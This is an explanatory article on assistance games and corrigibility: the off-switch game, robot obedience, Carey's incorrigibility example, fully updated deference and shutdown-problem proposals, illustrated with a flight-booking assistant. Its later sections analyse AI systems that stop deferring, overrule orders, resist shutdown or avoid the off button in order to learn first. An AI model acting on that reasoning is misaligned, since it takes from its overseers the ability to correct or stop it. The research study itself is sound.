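| Instructions | Right decision: Astra, Claude, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fully correct: Astra, Claude, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.6%, 85.7%, 92.1% | 50.8%, 32.2%, 50.8% |
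| Spell out what the answer must contain | 94.6%, 90.6%, 95.8% | 94.4%, 87.1%, 95.8% |
| Also request evidence, such as the best action in each case | 97.6%, 94.2%, 97.0% | 97.5%, 91.8%, 97.0% |

Most of the jump in the last column came from clarifying the original instructions, which didn't consistently specify where to put the action that followed a repair. The decisions also improved. The version that asked models to list the best action in each case may have worked best because listing makes them do the comparison that the rule requires. A separate reminder about when to intervene added little once the instructions were explicit.

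Li and colleagues' models intervened too often, while the reasoning models that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested asked too few questions. The two findings are compatible. Li and colleagues' models chose from a menu that included asking, and had to solve a logic puzzle to see that asking was unnecessary. In an ordinary conversation, nothing prompts the model to consider asking a question, and it can easily settle on one reading of the request.

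Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tries to correct the tendency to ask too little. An agent's single confidence score may be low because the task is hard or because the request is vague, and only vagueness calls for a question. Matsnev therefore prompts the model to report its confidence in the action separately from its uncertainty about the request, and the agent asks when that uncertainty passes a threshold. On household tasks, half of them with details missing, this raised the F1 score for asking at the right times by 73 percent over a single confidence score, averaged over five models. The test counts a question as right whenever a detail is missing, though some of those questions might be unnecessary by Li and colleagues' rule.

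### When to stop asking

The simplest stopping rule, which follows from the definition, is that the assistant stops when no remaining question is worth more than the burden it imposes. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) applies this rule to robots that can ask a person, during a task, to choose between two actions. The robot asks only if the best question's expected value exceeds a threshold c. In a driving simulation, it scored higher with fewer questions than robots that asked at random or whenever they were very uncertain. The researchers set c to produce a convenient number of questions, so it doesn't measure how much a question burdens the driver.

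Their robot values each question as if it were the last, a common shortcut that can make it stop too soon. In the traveller example, before any purchase, each θ has a probability of 1/3. One question about the 40-dollar premium is worth nothing, because even if the traveller chose the more expensive flight, paying would still have an expected value of −2.56 dollars. Two such questions together are worth 0.48 dollars, because two answers in favour of the more expensive flight would change the booking. At 20 cents a question, the pair is worth asking, but an assistant that looks only one question ahead would never ask the first. Valuing short sequences of questions avoids this but takes more computation.

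Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stop on the basis of how much the robot could lose by acting now. Their robot has enough demonstrations D when

$$P\bigl(\text{regret} \le \varepsilon \mid D\bigr) \ge \alpha$$

The robot draws reward functions from its posterior, computes the regret (the value its policy would lose) under each, and sorts the results. Because a small sample can miss bad cases, it uses a more pessimistic value than the sample's α-quantile. With 100 samples and α at 0.95, it takes roughly the second-largest regret instead of the sixth-largest. The researchers divide regret by the loss from acting at random, so a user can set ε as a percentage of that loss.

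Suppose the traveller's assistant must be 95 percent sure of losing no more than 5 dollars. After one purchase, declining the premium has a 0.53 probability of losing 10 dollars, so the assistant needs more evidence. After six purchases in a row, the probability that the traveller's valuation is 50 dollars is 0.952, so the assistant can stop gathering evidence and pay the premium. If a loss of 10 dollars were acceptable, it could decline immediately, since declining never loses more than that.

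On a grid of 25 squares, the robot's bound on its regret fell close to zero within five or six demonstrations and was almost always at least as large as the true regret. The rule ignores the effort a demonstration takes and whether it can help. If the loss depends on a direction in the preferences that demonstrations can't identify, the robot will keep requesting them. An assistant that decides by the value of information would stop asking because it can work out that the answers won't help, but the possible loss would remain.

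Both rules assume that the posterior is correct. The erratic traveller values an hour at 60 dollars, but the assistant has assumed too high a β and is nearly certain that the value is 50. It therefore declines to pay a premium of 55 dollars to save an hour. By its own calculation, learning θ exactly would be worth less than a cent, and the probability that declining loses nothing is more than 95 percent. The assistant therefore stops asking under both rules, and the traveller loses 5 dollars on every such booking.

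Double counting also makes an assistant undervalue further information. An assistant that counts one purchase five times assigns a probability of 0.92 to 50 dollars. It then values exact knowledge at 0.82 dollars instead of 5.26, and one more noisy answer at zero instead of 1.23 dollars.

Keeping some doubt about the choice model helps. Suppose the assistant gave a 10 percent probability to θ being 60 with a lower β, and 90 percent to θ being 50. Knowing θ exactly would then be worth 50 cents on each 55-dollar booking, or 5 dollars over ten bookings, which would justify a question or two at a premium the assistant hasn't tried. A designer can also schedule an occasional question regardless of its calculated value, since an assistant with a false posterior won't see a reason to ask.

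## When the system stops deferring to the person

An assistant that asks a question can ignore the answer, so asking can't make the booking worse on average. Deferring means following the traveller's present decision, including a mistaken veto that leaves them worse off. An assistant that aims to do what is best for the traveller can therefore have a reason to stop offering the veto, usually once it has become confident.

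### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that has a plan but doesn't know U, the plan's value to a person. The robot can bypass its off switch and carry out the plan at once, which yields a value of U for the person. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can announce the plan and wait for the person to either let the plan go ahead or switch the robot off.

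A person who never errs uses the switch exactly when U is negative. The gain from waiting, compared with the best the robot could do alone, is then

$$\Delta = E[\max(U, 0)] - \max(E[U],\, 0) \ge 0$$

The gain from waiting is above zero whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The argument is the same as for the value of information, and it relies on the person's use of the switch carrying information about U. If the person pressed the switch at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options.

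*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An assistant is considering an expensive hotel for Alice, and its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. Letting Alice decide is worth 18, because she approves 60 percent of the time and then gains 30 on average. If the range is −10 to 90, booking without asking is worth 40 and letting her decide is worth 40.5. The gain from deferring shrinks as the assistant becomes more certain that she would approve.

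Neth points out that such a small gain from deferring may disappear if the assistant sometimes mishears yes as no and no as yes. In the first case, deferring remains better until the assistant mishears about 31 percent of the answers. In the second, booking outright becomes better once it mishears just over 1 percent.

The guarantee also requires the assistant to maximise expected utility and to be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Neth notes that agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes sometimes prefer to avoid information, because it might mislead them. The tail rules that make an assistant cautious about bookings could therefore make it less willing to consult the traveller. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so a sophisticated system would have reason to doubt that it will always update correctly.

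### A veto from someone who makes mistakes

The traveller does make mistakes, and approves or vetoes the 40-dollar premium according to the same choice model as before, with β = 0.05. The table gives each option's expected value in dollars, starting from the flat prior.

| Purchases of the dearer flight so far | Acting alone | Deferring, if the traveller's veto is never wrong | Deferring, if β is 0.05 |
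|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.33 | −1.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.26 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 2.58 | 6.88 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 5.62 | 8.01 | 4.20 |
| 5 | 8.41 | 9.22 | 5.44 |

With an error-free veto, deferring is always better, though its advantage shrinks with each purchase after the first. With the real traveller, deferring is better after one or two purchases, but after three the assistant does better by booking the more expensive flight without offering a veto. It would expect a refusal 43 percent of the time, but a refusal would no longer change its decision, because it would still estimate that the flight was worth 3.29 dollars more than it cost.

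Suppose the three purchases were one purchase that the assistant counted three times. The assistant books without asking and expects to gain 5.62 dollars. Based on that one purchase, booking loses 2.56 dollars on average, while deferring would gain 1.23. The assistant has stopped deferring because of a single observation, so the traveller can no longer prevent the mistake by objecting.

Ending deference isn't always a fault. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and π(U) is the probability that the person approves, they prove that

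$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(\text{correction})$$

Here π′ is the slope of π, and a correction is any decision that goes against what the robot would have done alone. The first term is what the person's judgement adds, because approval becomes more likely as U rises. The second is the loss that corrections would cause if they came at random.

For the flight assistant's choice model, the two terms balance when |μ| equals βσ²/2. At that point, a correction is as likely to cost the traveller any given amount as to save it. The assistant therefore gains by deferring only if

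$$|\mu| < \frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}$$

From a flat prior, the variance after n balanced choices is about 1600/n, so this limit is 40/n dollars. After 16 choices, the assistant consults the traveller only when it expects to gain or lose less than 2.50 dollars. After 100 choices the limit is 40 cents, so in practice it consults the traveller only about near-ties.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) objects that bell curves and this pattern of errors are typically unrealistic. It shows that five statistics determine what the robot does, for any belief and any kind of irrationality. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a version where the person first signals a preference and the robot estimates utilities from the signal. It proves that, when the person has limited rationality, the robot keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain about those utilities.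 An assistant that stores only a single best guess about what a fallible traveller wants therefore never gains by deferring.

Designers can also improve the veto. If the assistant showed the price and the time saved before asking, the traveller might decide more carefully, with β at 0.2 for that decision. Deferring after three purchases would then be worth $6.84, more than acting without asking.

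### When disobedience serves the person

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask how much a person loses if a robot follows every order. In their model, the person orders an action in each round, and the robot learns the person's preferences from the orders but chooses its own action. A robot that acts on the posterior mean of those preferences does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. Obeying every order is the best policy only if the person never errs.

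For example, suppose the assistant knows that an hour is worth 50 dollars to the traveller. If it follows every order about whether to pay a 40-dollar premium to save an hour, the traveller gains 6.22 dollars per booking on average, because 38 percent of the orders are mistakes. If it always books the more expensive flight, the traveller gains 10 dollars. In the researchers' simulations, with ten actions and ten features, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were right. People who made more errors eventually gained more from this, but the robot took longer to learn what they wanted.

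These results assume that the robot's model is correct. When the simulated robot's model lacked some of the features the person cared about, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Extra, irrelevant features made the robot obey more than it needed to, but it still reached the full advantage eventually. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

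A robot of this kind refuses even the first order if no preference in its model would make that order the best one. This happens to the traveller who values an hour at 70 dollars, because the assistant considers values only up to 50 dollars. If this traveller orders a flight that saves an hour and costs 60 dollars more, every value it considers implies a loss of at least 10 dollars. The assistant will refuse the order however often the traveller repeats it.

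A wrong β has a similar effect. The erratic traveller values an hour at 60 dollars, but the assistant estimates 50 dollars, with a standard deviation of 2. If this traveller asks for a flight with a 55-dollar premium, the assistant calculates an expected loss of 5 dollars. This is far above its 10-cent limit for deferring, so it overrules the order. Following this traveller's orders would have gained 2.66 dollars per booking on average.

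Milli and colleagues show that a robot that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate acts the same whatever β it assumes, because a wrong β multiplies all its weights by the same factor. This result doesn't hold for the flight assistant, because its designer fixed the weight on a dollar. For it to hold, the assistant would have to learn that weight too, from choices at several premiums.

The same estimate can signal missing features, because a robot that uses it will follow a first order whenever some setting of the weights makes that order best. The researchers had their robot obey the first ten orders unconditionally and check, for each one, whether an estimate from that order alone would have led it to obey. If the estimates disagreed with the orders too often, the robot kept obeying permanently. This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well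 when none were.

### Faults that a shutdown command doesn't reach

Safety researchers call a system corrigible if it, in a definition that *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) takes from Soares and colleagues, "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that preference uncertainty doesn't provide this when the system contains a mistake. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot pursues a reward that only the person knows.)

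In Carey's example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person and the other is worth 1. There is a 10 percent chance that a programmer has made a sign error that makes the system compute the first action's value as 2 + 52θ. A faulty system prefers the first action whatever θ is. In 5 percent of games, the system is faulty and θ is 1, so the person loses 50. These losses average 2.50 per game, more than the 2 that a person can gain at best.

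Adding a shutdown button doesn't help. A command to stop gives the faulty system evidence about θ, but the system calculates that continuing is worth at least 2 under either value of θ and stopping is worth 0. It interprets the command correctly but has no reason to follow it. Carey notes that a wrong prior would cause the same problem with a trivial change to the example. The guarantees in the off-switch game and in *Should Robots be Obedient?* don't apply, because both assume that the system's posterior is correct.

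The test with the first ten orders can also fail. Suppose a system records a good action and a bad one as the same action because it can't tell them apart. The person always picks the good one, so the system predicts every order correctly and passes the test. It then takes over and performs the bad action every time.

### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their game is limited because the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide. After one purchase, for example, an assistant would expect 5.26 dollars if it could lock the booking screen, read the traveller's old emails until it knew θ exactly and then book, compared with 1.23 dollars from deferring.

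Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute based a general objection on this, set out in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*. An AI system considers three utility functions equally likely, and no outcome is close to the best for all three. It starts to pursue the first, sees its programmers heading for the off switch, and concludes that the first is wrong. It can now aim for a compromise between the other two, or shut down and leave the decision to the programmers, who know which function is right.

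Suppose the best outcome under the true function is worth 1, a compromise is worth 0.5, and people working without the system would achieve 0.6. Shutting down is better than the compromise, even though people are much worse at the task than the system. But the system can also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which function is right, and then pursue that one. This is worth nearly 1, so it is better than shutting down.

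A designer can't prevent this by making the true utility function impossible to learn. The case for shutting down depended on people acting on the true function, and if they do, watching them reveals which one it is. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that observation can still leave some doubt about the true goal, even if the person almost never errs, when the observed action is best under both that goal and a rival. But doubt that no evidence can resolve doesn't produce deference either, because by the posterior-mean theorem, the system then acts as if it had a single fixed utility function.

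The problem also arises before the system has finished learning. If the system foresees that it will later be able to pursue its goal directly, it already has a reason to avoid shutdown. For the same reason, it would resist changes to its learning rule.

#### The replies

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell. Russell argued that a system could become certain of a terrible utility function only if its prior had ruled out everything else. If the prior excluded the true function but included one that was 0.1 percent off, people would still get at least 99.9 percent of the possible value, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. Yudkowsky answered that a system stops exploring when further evidence is no longer worth collecting, which can happen well before it is certain. He expects that, by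 then, the mean estimate from any learning rule people can currently state would be far from human values.

Defenders of preference uncertainty also question whether the system would be wrong to resist shutdown. If the true utility function is among its hypotheses and its beliefs are sound, it resists only when shutdown would leave people worse off. A more capable system should misjudge this less often. They argue that updated deference is therefore no strong argument against the approach, and that the remaining problems are the familiar one of choosing a good prior and the extra work of keeping beliefs accurate when competitors skip it.

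The reply is correct, but it requires the learning procedure to give the right answer in the limit of unlimited data. Many people want corrigible systems because they doubt that anyone can write such a procedure. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* explains that engineers improve a design by testing it, finding the problems and fixing them, and that a system that isn't corrigible generally has incentives to interfere with this process. Uncertainty may still be useful for a long time if systems remain far from the limit of unlimited data.

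Another response is that no rational system could meet the critics' demand to accept corrections forever without ever concluding that the person correcting it is confused. A good Bayesian system would still take well-founded corrections seriously. If frightened people tried to switch it off and its model had given that a one-in-a-billion chance, it should treat the attempt as evidence that its model is missing a hypothesis, and look for new ones. But Bayes' rule doesn't supply new hypotheses, so the system would need a separate procedure for detecting when all its hypotheses explain the evidence poorly.

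The disagreement is mainly about whether the model includes the person's true preferences. Astral Codex Ten frames it as whether the system could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. If an hour is worth 50 dollars to the traveller and the choice model is right, the assistant's growing independence saves money. If an hour is worth 70 dollars and the model excludes that value, the assistant overrules the traveller whenever saving an hour costs an extra 60 dollars, and more evidence doesn't help. Defenders regard this as a failure of the prior, which some other part of the design should prevent. Critics had hoped that uncertainty would prevent it, and they are right that it doesn't. Uncertainty among wrong hypotheses can make a system hesitate between them, but it gives the system no reason to defer to someone whose preferences it has ruled out.

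### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to keep some probability on hypotheses that nobody has modelled. Suppose that, after three purchases, the assistant allows a 1 percent chance that the more expensive flight would cost the traveller 200 dollars for a reason not on its list, such as a connection in a country that requires a visa. Suppose it also assumes that the traveller would always catch this. Deferring is now worth 4.16 dollars and acting alone 3.56, so the assistant offers the veto again, and a refusal would change its decision.

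But someone has to choose the 1 percent and the 200 dollars, and say what the unknown hypothesis predicts. If trouble-free bookings lower that hypothesis's probability below 0.7 percent, the assistant stops deferring again. Arbital makes the general point that a system will update on any structure of uncertainty it has been given. Carey adds that a system would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Adding more features, as Milli and colleagues suggest, is easier but covers only part of what could matter.

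A designer can instead cap how certain the assistant can become from any amount of evidence. If the assistant never counts its record as more than ten balanced choices, its limit for deferring stays at 4 dollars. It expects the erratic traveller's 55-dollar request to lose 5 dollars, so it still wouldn't defer. It would defer only if the cap were below eight choices, or below four if the error were twice as large. A cap that low would discard most of what the assistant could have learned. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Making it more uncertain strengthened its incentive to wait but lowered its value to the person, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

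The remaining option is to require deference regardless of the system's uncertainty. In Carey's example, hard-coding the system to obey a shutdown command turns a losing game into one worth 0.9 to the person. But a faulty system will then avoid reaching the button if it can. Rewarding it generously for shutting down makes it shut itself down even when it works properly. Making the shutdown reward equal to what the system would have expected from continuing works if avoiding the button slightly lowers its reward, but fails if avoiding the button slightly raises it, for instance by letting the system reuse the button's hardware. Carey recommends a small module with verified code that can override everything else, in a system that has no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. He thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't provide one.

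Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems showing that agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent may prefer one way of spending ten steps to another, but it has no preference between ten steps and five. He proves that, under some further conditions, the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is, and he argues that this keeps it both useful and willing to shut down. The proposal doesn't depend on getting the agent's other preferences right, but training does have to produce the required pattern of preferences. An agent that ignores the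 chance of being stopped could also plan badly for it, for example by buying an outbound ticket without considering that someone might switch it off before it books the return.

An unconditional veto also means accepting mistaken vetoes. In the flight example, a traveller with β at 0.05 wrongly refuses a flight worth 10 dollars more than its price 38 percent of the time, but one worth 100 dollars more less than 1 percent of the time. Because larger mistakes are rarer, the average loss from wrong refusals never exceeds about 5.57 dollars per booking, however much the flight is worth. An assistant with a wrong model can lose the traveller far more by overruling a correct refusal, so the veto should be unconditional for an adult booking flights. The limit on losses depends on the person taking more care when more is at stake, and we can't rely on a toddler in a moving car to do that.
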